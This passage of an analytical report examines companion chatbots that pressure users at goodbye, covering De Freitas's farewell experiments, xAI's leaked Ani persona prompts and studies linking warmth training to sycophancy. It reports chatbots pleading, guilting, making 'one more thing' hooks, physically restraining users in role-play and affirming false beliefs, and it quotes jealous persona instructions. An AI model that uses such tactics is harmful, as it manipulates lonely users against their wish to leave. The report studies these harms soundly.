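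### How popularity selects characters

PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, too many for any company to have written them all, and Character.ai's millions come from its users. The researchers picked at random from the popular characters shown on screen on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so their figures describe the characters people are likely to meet and may not apply to the typical character on each site.

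This matters because popularity can favour clingy characters even if the model never changes. Suppose that one character in ten is clingy, and that clingy characters draw three times as many messages as the others (both numbers are invented). They then receive a quarter of all messages:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.25$$

If the app puts the characters with the most messages at the top of the screen, new users will meet those characters even more often. People who write characters can see which ones do well, and some will write more like them. An engagement measure then selects which characters spread, even though nobody has trained a model on it. Neither explanation fully covers this case, because the persona produces the pleading and engagement determines how many people see the persona.

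The audit gives mixed support for this idea. On the three apps where the researchers chose popular characters, 47.5% of replies were manipulative, compared with 22% on Replika and Chai. But Character.ai, one of those three, had a slightly lower rate than Replika, so apps with popular characters don't always have higher rates. A proper test would compare popular characters with obscure ones on the same app.

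Characters written by users are a weaker explanation for Replika's manipulative replies. Each conversation began with a new profile, and almost a third of the replies were still manipulative. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that in an earlier study about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, so a lover's manner would suit many of them. Even so, the company is responsible for how a new companion behaves.

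### What xAI told Ani

Companies made needy products long before language models. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996 with a small digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Its designers decided that it should need looking after. Documents from one chatbot company show that it made the same decision, which makes the persona view much stronger.

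In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok. The best known is Ani, a young woman drawn in anime style. In the week of the launch, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted xAI's description of her as "codependent". Grok's website later exposed the prompts for Ani and other personas, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

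The Washington Post obtained source code from the site and verified it. In the newspaper's 2026 investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote the instructions for the companion Ani, including "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS." Ani was also instructed to shout expletives when jealous. The developers wanted another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third prompt included the line "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story", which directly instructs the chatbot to do what a continuation label would reward.

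A longer text reposted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt* contains the lines about Ani that the Post verified. It casts her as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" and tells her to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic. It has no instruction about goodbyes. The closest is a rule that she should give a brief reply such as "Ok" when a user asks for silence, which is the opposite of pleading. So if Ani begs someone not to log off, the model is inferring from the rest of the description how such a girlfriend would react.

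For the 2025 New York Times article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a user named Carlos who had been talking to Ani four or five times a day. He told Ani that he was married and did not want their future conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he said. The chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy, as xAI had instructed. This is one man's recollection, and he was setting a limit rather than saying goodbye, but few other cases include both the instruction and the behaviour.

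xAI is unusual in one respect. Conger notes that smaller companies which allow intimate content usually leave it to users to create the characters. On those apps a company could blame a user for a jealous persona, whereas xAI wrote Ani's itself. It also chose what Grok learned from. Former employees told the Post that xAI had originally advised staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so as not to teach the chatbot to produce it, and that this had changed by the summer of 2025. The change concerned sex rather than pleading, but it shows that training text is partly a company's choice as well.

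### When a metric shapes the prompt

The Ani documents support the persona view on one point, because they show that xAI could get a possessive chatbot by asking for one in a few lines of text, without reinforcement learning. Those lines would have been there even if the company had stopped training on user feedback.

However, they don't show that session scores are unimportant. Two of the people who spoke to the Post said that in meeting after meeting, Musk championed a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Ani appeared weeks after he returned to the company's offices. The companions also gave users points for long conversations, according to online guides that Conger cites, and users who reached higher levels unlocked more sexual content.

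A score can therefore lead to emotional pressure through employees' decisions as well as through training. For example, a manager might ask for more minutes of use, and a developer might write a jealous girlfriend persona, which the company keeps because minutes go up. The employees are then selecting for engagement, much as the reward model does in Chai's system. This also makes the proposed experiment less decisive, because pressure from such a persona would count as a persona effect even though the company wrote the persona to raise engagement.

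In Karpas's interview, De Freitas says that chatbots could in theory provide their benefits without manipulation, but that an app with an incentive to keep people talking will manipulate them unless they catch on. If so, changing the training score would do little if the company still judged its prompts and characters by minutes of use. xAI is the only one of these companies whose prompts and internal metric have both become public, and it didn't answer the Post's questions. So there is no public record of whether its developers wrote Ani's jealousy to raise user active seconds or because they thought a jealous girlfriend would be fun.

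## The case for letting chatbots express affection

People who think the worry about emotional pressure is exaggerated usually start from the point that a user who picks a jealous girlfriend from a menu of characters may want one. Adults can choose an expressive chatbot, just as they choose sad films and needy friends. People don't call it manipulation when a friend says "I'll miss you" at the end of a visit, so it seems odd to forbid a chatbot to say it to someone who enjoys hearing it.

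Fiction strengthens the argument. Someone rehearsing a breakup scene needs a character who can be hurt, and a villain who accepts every goodbye politely is unconvincing. A rule against displays of hurt or longing would stop some pleas, but it would also spoil many stories. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank ITIF, cites research suggesting that imagined relationships with characters or celebrities give young people a "safe forum" to explore their own personalities.

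Users have also objected when companies made chatbots less warm. Many found GPT-5's tone "emotionless" at its launch in August 2025. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the backlash made OpenAI partially restore the previous model within 24 hours.

People can also feel worse after saying goodbye to a cold chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks and varied how warm it was. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

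### Relief after fifteen minutes

The main evidence that companions help lonely people comes from Julian De Freitas, who also led the audit of manipulative goodbyes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a fifteen-minute activity.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
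|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, while the change after watching YouTube was too small to rule out chance. The groups were small, partly because half the recruits were excluded for failing a check question, but the results held when the researchers included them.

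A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, is more relevant to affection. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but with different instructions. A caring companion cut loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal, unemotional assistant by 2.1. A bot that handled only grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic made no difference. People also felt more "heard" by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. The impersonal assistant clearly helped lonely people much less, though affection may not explain the whole gap, because the assistant also kept its answers short and stuck to tasks.

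In a third experiment, 314 people talked to the companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points per session. But the gap between them and a control group, who only filled in a daily questionnaire, didn't grow over the week. The marketing scholar Hermann, quoted by Schoenberger, describes the research as evidence of "momentary relief", which seems right.

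The sessions had a fixed length, and the researchers had tuned the companion to be "caring and friendly but not overly enthusiastic", so this relief did not depend on the companion resisting a goodbye. The results are a good argument for letting chatbots express warmth, but they don't support letting them plead with users to stay.

### What happens after a few weeks

Longer trials are less encouraging. In a joint OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Participants ended slightly less lonely on average but socialised less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

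The trial's most famous result is that people who talked for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but participants decided how long to talk, and lonelier people may simply have talked more.

The randomized part of the trial is more favorable to expressive chatbots. It assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral, professional voice, or speak to a more emotional one. For the same time spent, users of the emotional voice were less dependent by the end than those who typed. An automated classifier judged that the neutral voice failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the emotional voice. However, the emotional voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest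 that voice chats may have cut people off before they finished speaking, so the emotional voice's warmth may not be the cause.

Two newer trials had the control groups that this one lacked. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-year university students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another student or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did ease negative moods more than the journal did, as UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports. Students with a human partner were the most likely to continue afterwards.

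*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* fairly objects that the paired students in this trial had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The senior researcher, Elizabeth Dunn, adds that students have plenty of other company, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people such as the elderly.

The other trial is much larger, with 12,365 French adults. Half had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, and the rest carried on as normal. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and saw friends and family less. The trial's working paper, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, is the best evidence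 so far that such conversations can make loneliness worse. But Osmonbekov doesn't give the size of the changes, and a sample this big can detect very small ones. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot, but doesn't say whether there was a control group.

Observational research on companion users is consistent with the French trial's results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. These links were weak, and the researchers measured time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappiness could have come first.

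Talking to a warm chatbot can make someone feel better that night, but doing so every night for a month doesn't reliably make them less lonely and may make them slightly lonelier. This weakens the claim that companion chatbots treat loneliness. It weakens the autonomy argument less, since people can reasonably enjoy things that don't improve their wellbeing.

### How much warmth people want

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the most useful one for deciding how to score a session, because they varied the chatbot's warmth directly. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They multiplied it by a number $\lambda$ and added the result to that activity. At $\lambda = -1$ the chatbot was formal and distant, at $0$ it behaved as usual, and at $+1$ it joked, claimed feelings and showed strong interest in the user.

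People liked moderate warmth best, at about $\lambda = 0.5$, and responded negatively to the maximum. This somewhat supports the idea that users' choices will limit how much affection chatbots express.

But the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in users' engagement ratings fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. A company that chose a version based on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much users want warmth later. The warm versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

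About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one extra person to show this pattern. Defenders of companion chatbots could reply that excitement fades in good friendships too. The researchers accept this, but note that friends normally come to understand each other better, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

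### Leaving the choice to users and parents

Ambrose bases policy proposals, mainly for children, on the case for affection. In ITIF's report, Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against specific documented harms, such as procedures for conversations about suicide, but opposes blanket bans and government time limits. Ambrose also opposes rules against sycophancy, arguing that the term is too vague, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. Ambrose would let platforms offer settings for this instead.

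Some of the evidence for this argument also weakens it. Ambrose concludes that people enjoy affirming language, citing a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. But if people prefer a chatbot that advises them badly, their preference is a poor guide to whether it serves them. *Research Sheds Light on the Promise and Peril of AI* (Butcher, 2026) describes Stanford research in which models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

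Parental controls also do nothing for adults, and the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed about pleading and threatening companions were all adults.

### Enjoying the company and agreeing to the plea

Critics can accept almost all of the autonomy argument and still object to chatbots pressuring users to stay when they try to leave. Enjoying a chatbot's affection doesn't mean agreeing to that pressure. Affection can also make a plea to stay harder to refuse. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes how companions that act as if they have feelings can leave users feeling responsible for them.

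Role-play complicates this reply, because a user can agree in advance to a scene in which a character begs. That agreement covers the character's pleas when someone in the story leaves a castle, but it doesn't obviously cover pleas when the user needs to sleep before work. The user types both kinds of goodbye in the same chat, so "I have to go now" could mean either.

A second reply is that some users say they can't stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. They found that people escaped into role-play, relied on a chatbot as a companion, or endlessly pursued questions. People described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to quit. Because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", the study can't show how common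 compulsive use is. Ambrose doubts that "addiction" is the right word, and so do other researchers.

The study by Shen and colleagues has evidence for both sides. Role-play is one of its three patterns, so fiction isn't necessarily safe. But their main explanation is that chatbots give people exactly what they want with almost no effort, which can keep someone up all night even if the chatbot never makes them feel guilty about leaving. Removing pleas wouldn't solve that problem. They also give an example of pressure at an exit. In 2025, Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", though this warning came from the app's menu and not from a chatbot's reply.

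### Does training for warmth make chatbots less accurate?

The third reply is that warmth has drawbacks even when users want it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

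The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract's figure is much higher, at 10 to 30 points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

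To check that training in general wasn't the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so their errors seem to come from a tendency to agree with users rather than from lost knowledge.

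That is a serious problem for a companion that lonely people ask for medical advice. But the study's definition of warmth included "validating language", so training the models to be kind may also have taught them to agree with users. A good friend can comfort someone who is sad without agreeing that the Earth is flat.

Later work suggests that the effects of warmth training depend on the examples used. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that training for warmth also made models easier to talk into producing harmful material, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening on their own test. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by rewriting the users' messages in the training conversations to be more disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. These examples presumably trained the model to be warm without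 giving in. The study covered safety, not factual accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the same method would fix wrong answers.

### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders and critics of affectionate chatbots agree more than their slogans suggest. Ambrose, a defender, calls it a "negative" use when a companion becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" because a user hasn't logged in every day. On the critical side, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges that well-designed companions could strengthen users' autonomy and their relationships with other people. Hardly anyone wants to stop a chatbot from saying "sleep well" to someone who needs to sleep, or defends one that replies "you're not going".

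They disagree about replies like "I'll miss you", and about who should decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a setting for children that stops chatbots from expressing emotions or forming bonds, which would remove the phrase as well as the pleas. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes a legal duty of loyalty that would stop companies from creating emotional dependence. Ambrose would keep the phrase and let parents turn it off.

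## Whether pressure at goodbye raises engagement and ratings

De Freitas and colleagues tested five kinds of emotional pressure at goodbye in experiments, and all five kept people talking for longer. Nobody has measured how these tactics affect a session's rating. But participants' other answers suggest that pleading and coercion would lower ratings, while the fear-of-missing-out (FOMO) hook, which kept people talking longest, would barely lower them.

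### How many sessions contain a goodbye

A reply to a goodbye can only lengthen sessions in which the user says goodbye. The researchers searched three sets of chat logs for stock goodbye phrases and found them in between 11.5% and 23.2% of sessions. In their closing discussion they round this to "nearly a quarter", which fits only the top of the range. But the true share could be higher, because the search misses goodbyes like "my dinner's burning".

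These rates limit how much a company can gain. In the main experiment, the FOMO hook drew about 3.4 more messages from the user than a plain goodbye did. If it worked equally well on real users, the average session would grow by between

$$0.115 \times 3.37 \approx 0.39 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.232 \times 3.37 \approx 0.78$$

messages. In an app whose users send 20 messages per session (an invented figure), that is a rise of 2% to 4%. Some of Chai's live tests had margins of error of about that size, so a company could start or stop using hooks without seeing a clear change in its averages. A reward model is more likely to pick up the difference, because it learns from individual replies and can compare what happens after different answers to a goodbye.

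### Six replies to the same farewell

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,178 adults online and kept the 1,161 who passed two simple check questions. The participants chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a bot that ran on GPT-4 and imitated the style of popular companion apps. A pop-up then told them their required time was over and asked them to choose one of three farewells. They sent it and waited for Jessie's answer.

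The researchers randomly assigned that answer to be either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit of companion apps, one for each tactic except ignoring the farewell. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could press it at once or continue chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't announce this in advance, so the payment wasn't a reason to stay.

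The averages below count only what happened after Jessie's reply:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| FOMO hook | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

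All five tactics beat the plain goodbye on all three measures, by margins that chance is very unlikely to explain. The widely reported 14-fold increase is the hook's effect on messages. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the hook and 0.23 after a plain goodbye, and the difference, 3.37, is between 14 and 15 times 0.23. The multiple is so large because few people write after a plain goodbye; an average of 0.23 messages means that at most 23% of people sent any. In absolute terms, the hook kept people about 80 seconds longer and got them to write about fifteen more words.

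The hook's lead over the other tactics depends on how engagement is measured. It did more than twice as well as any other tactic when measured by messages, but barely beat the reply in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm when measured by words. People who got the hook averaged about five words per message, while those who got the other tactics averaged about ten. A company that counted words would therefore find the coercive reply nearly as useful as the hook, which relies on curiosity.

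The researchers told participants to say goodbye. Someone who was enjoying the chat might have been glad of a reason to stay, and in that case Jessie didn't override a wish to leave. The researchers also told everyone to wait for the reply, so everyone saw the tactics. Users of a real app can leave without reading the reply. The experiment therefore probably makes the tactics look more effective than they would be in an app.

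The results also may not apply to the whole tactic, because the hook was always the same "one more thing" line. The experiment can't show whether the offer of a selfie would work as well. The figures also include people's answers to Jessie's later messages, and in some conversations it kept pleading with lines such as "Don't I matter to you at all?"

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply appeared. The researchers asked about curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, with three statements for each on a 100-point scale. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some intermediate step. For curiosity, the calculation is

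$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

where $a$ is how much the tactic raises curiosity and $b$ is how much more people write for each extra point of curiosity, comparing people who got the same reply.

Curiosity helped explain why the hook increased all three measures of engagement. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time. Angry people seem to have sent a quick correction and left. Psychologists call this reactance, the anger and pushback people feel when they sense that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. One person replied "Are you threatening me?" to the message in which Jessie grabs the user's arm.

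Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The result for guilt is surprising, since "I exist solely for you" looks designed to make people feel guilty. But the researchers had doubted that guilt would matter, because it usually depends on closeness and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. The plea also made people less curious about what Jessie would write next, which may have led some to leave sooner.

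Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers could randomly assign only the replies, not how participants felt about them. Participants also rated their feelings after any extra chatting. Someone who had just spent three minutes finding out what the "one more thing" was might well infer from this that they had been curious.

The researchers also read a sample of 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, fifty for each tactic. A message could fall into more than one category:

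| Jessie's reply | Curious | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMO hook | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Pressure to respond | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Premature exit | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
| Emotional neglect | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |

Across the sample, 75.4% of participants restated that they wanted to leave. Although the researchers had scripted the first goodbye, this is good evidence that most participants weren't simply enjoying themselves. A continuation label that requires only one more message would also count each restated goodbye as a success.

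Politeness was more common than anger for every tactic. More than half of those who answered the plea were polite, and one told Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Participants didn't rate how polite they felt they had to be, so the mediation analysis couldn't compare politeness with curiosity. This matters most for the hook, because the researchers counted replies like "Sure what is it?" as curiosity, but a person with no interest in the answer might write the same thing to be polite.

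### Five minutes of chat is enough

The third study tested whether the hook works only after a longer conversation. The researchers recruited 1,170 people to match the US population and kept 1,160. Half chatted with Jessie for five minutes and half for fifteen. Within each group, some people got the hook and others got the plain goodbye.

The hook again increased time, messages and words, by about as much after five minutes as after fifteen. This is the only direct replication of the farewell effect published so far, and it comes from the same team and covers only the hook. A plea might well work better on someone who has grown fond of the chatbot, but ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't show that.

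The study also measured curiosity and enjoyment again, on the same 100-point scales:

| | Curiosity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, plain goodbye | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| Five minutes, FOMO hook | 68.4 | 57.5 |
| Fifteen minutes, plain goodbye | 52.5 | 57.7 |
| Fifteen minutes, FOMO hook | 67.7 | 56.8 |

The hook made people more curious but had no detectable effect on enjoyment. The researchers treat this as a sign of manipulation, because people stayed without expecting to have more fun. That is reasonable, but the enjoyment questions covered only whether continuing would be fun, not whether the whole session had been good or whether people were glad afterwards that they had stayed.

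Curiosity also explains less of the effect than the researchers' summary suggests. After five minutes of chat, the hook raised curiosity by 18 points, and each point was associated with about 0.017 more messages, which gives an indirect effect of 0.30 messages. After fifteen minutes, the indirect effect was 0.25 messages. The hook's total effect was 3.37 messages in the earlier experiment, and it was statistically about as strong in this one. If the totals were similar, measured curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of the hook's effect.

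Part of the gap is probably measurement error, since three questions asked afterwards measure a passing feeling only roughly. But the hook's form may matter more. "I want to say one more thing" prompts the user to tell the chatbot to go ahead, and then to respond to what it says. Someone could send three messages this way out of habit, with only mild interest in the answer. If so, a company could lengthen sessions with almost any unfinished remark.

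### Which tactics made people want to quit

After the main experiment, one participant complained on Reddit with a screenshot of Jessie's replies, and others called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". One wrote that it had given them "the ICK". Another was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. Annoyed people are more likely to comment on such a post, but the thread prompted the researchers to study the backlash properly.

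The fourth study recruited 1,186 people, again to match the US population, and kept 1,137. Participants imagined using an app from a made-up company called Companiona and, rather than chatting with a bot, read a short exchange in which a user says goodbye and the companion answers with one of the six replies. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it, whether the company should be liable for the message, and whether it deserved to be sued.

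The table gives average scores out of 100. A dagger marks a score that differs from the plain goodbye's score by more than chance would easily explain.

| Companion's reply | Would quit | Would complain to others | Company liable | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 45.6 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 73.8† | 67.3† | 76.0† | 37.4† |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0† | 62.1† | 75.7† | 31.0† |
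| Pressure to respond | 60.2† | 52.0† | 60.7 | 20.5 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 65.8† | 16.2 |
| FOMO hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 63.8 | 17.2 |

Coercion and pleading did badly on all four measures. The hook was indistinguishable from a plain goodbye on these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative. The researchers suggest that its polite, pleasant tone softens the reaction. The hook was also more useful to a company than coercion or pleading, the two tactics people objected to most, because it drew more than twice as many messages as either in the main experiment.

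These numbers are hard to take at face value for two reasons. First, even a harmless goodbye scored 46 out of 100 for wanting to quit and 58 for holding the company liable, so the scores are better for comparing replies than for predicting how many users would leave. Second, the plain goodbye had changed from the earlier experiments, where Jessie wished people "a calm and peaceful day", to "Okay. That's all for now". The researchers chose this wording to be more neutral, as a check on their earlier results. It is a little curt, though, and if it put some people off, the comparison may have hidden a small penalty for the hook.

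Imagining an app is also different from using one. Someone who reads "Please don't leave, I need you!" as an observer can judge it coolly. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for six months might find it touching, or might be angry and stay anyway. It is easier to intend to quit an app when you aren't actually using it.

### When people notice the bait

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses a FOMO hook. Participants who read about Companiona did rate the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but the survey's direct question about manipulation may have made them look for it. In the live chats, only about 4% of those who answered the hook reacted negatively.

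When people perceive that a message is meant to manipulate them, curiosity does less to keep them in the conversation, according to the abstract for a 2026 talk by De Freitas, published that year in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*. The original abstract didn't mention this finding. The talk's abstract calls it a "cognitive defense" but doesn't give the size of the effect.

If the defence is strong, hooks should become less effective with repetition. A user who has stayed for "one more thing" five times and heard nothing interesting will probably leave on the sixth. This would limit the damage, and experiments with a single goodbye would then overstate how well hooks work in daily use.

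But it could also push companies towards hooks that are harder to spot, as could a detector that misses some hooks. De Freitas says in Karpas's interview that the tactics people don't notice may be the most harmful. A language model can keep producing new variations, including some based on what the user was just talking about, so users may never get used to any one line.

### Guilt in longer relationships

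The experiments tested adults, on average in their forties, who were new to the chatbot. Many people who use companion apps are younger and have used their chatbot for months. De Freitas and colleagues list both teenagers and long-term use as open questions. Guilt is the mechanism most likely to work differently in long-term users, because it depends on a closeness that a single chat can't provide.

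Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that such closeness develops. In their four-week trial, participants rated each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. The average rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, and somewhat faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month also had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye as people in a separate group who had talked to it once. The researchers didn't assign people to these two groups at random, so this comparison is only suggestive.

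Those who chose to say goodbye were also much sadder about the conversations ending, with an average score of 66, compared with 36 for those who left without saying it. If companion users are similar, pressure at goodbye will mostly reach the people who find it hardest to part. The experiments with Jessie can't show this, because every participant had to say goodbye.

Chen and Hiniker coined the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that benefit the product at the user's expense by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The man in their study who rushed to reassure his companion that he wouldn't stop talking to her seems to have acted out of guilt. But interviews can't show how much longer he stayed than he would have after a simple "good luck with your studying". Nobody has yet run the farewell experiment on people with an established companion.

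### Romance in long conversations

Chat logs cover longer relationships, but they make it much harder to separate cause from effect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT models. The researchers had a language model label each message for features such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and then estimated how long conversations continued after messages with each feature. In outline, the regression is

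$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{feature} + \gamma \cdot \text{position} + \varepsilon$$

Here "feature" is 1 if the message contains, for example, romantic interest and 0 if it doesn't. "Position" is how far through the conversation the message comes, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. Because the left side is a logarithm, $e^\beta$ gives a ratio. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, and above 1.5 for chatbots' claims of sentience.

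These ratios could be this large even if romance had no effect on length. Suppose one person has a ten-message chat about spreadsheets and another has a thousand-message romantic conversation. Halfway through, the first has 5 messages left and the second has 500. The regression would link romance to 100 times as many remaining messages, even if the second person would have talked just as long without it. Controlling for position doesn't help, because the messages being compared both come at the halfway point.

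The data probably include differences like this. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night may be lonelier, or more inclined to fall in love with it, than someone who asks a quick question. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because many messages came from the same person, but this doesn't remove differences between talkative users and others.

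The order of events is also unclear. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, so it was often responding to interest the user had already shown. The researchers write that romance and claims of sentience could "promote or result from" excessive use.

The sample is also a problem because many participants came from a support group and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. The labels are imperfect too, matching the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time. The logs show what happens in very harmful cases, but they add little to the evidence that affection lengthens sessions. A proper test would randomly vary how romantic a chatbot is and let people stop when they like. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied warmth, but they asked participants to talk for five to ten minutes,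 so their trial can't show whether affection lengthens sessions either.

### What a rating would probably miss

A company that measures engagement in seconds, messages or words has a reason to favour every tactic in the main experiment. The effect on ratings has to be inferred, because De Freitas and colleagues never asked anyone to rate a session with stars or a thumbs-up. The closest substitutes are anger, enjoyment and the wish to quit.

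Judging by those, coercion and pleading would probably lower ratings. A third of the people who answered the restraint message reacted negatively, as did a fifth of those who answered the plea, and both messages made readers much more inclined to quit. Pressure to respond would probably lower ratings somewhat too. The hook would probably be rated about the same as a plain goodbye, since it didn't change enjoyment or make people want to quit or complain.

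Combining the two kinds of score wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that a company gives a reply one point for each extra message it draws and takes away one point for every ten points by which it raises the wish to quit. This treats the wish to quit as a stand-in for a bad rating and combines results from different groups of people, so it is only an illustration. Measured against a plain goodbye, the tactics would score as follows:

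- emotional neglect: −1.7
- physical or coercive restraint: −1.5
- pressure to respond: −0.2
- premature exit: +0.5
- FOMO hook: +3.6

Giving more weight to the wish to quit would eventually push premature exit below zero too. No weight would do this to the hook, because readers were slightly less keen to quit after it than after the plain goodbye, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A company that added ratings to its engagement score might therefore remove the begging but keep the hook. Complaints would fall, and the company could reasonably believe it had fixed the problem.

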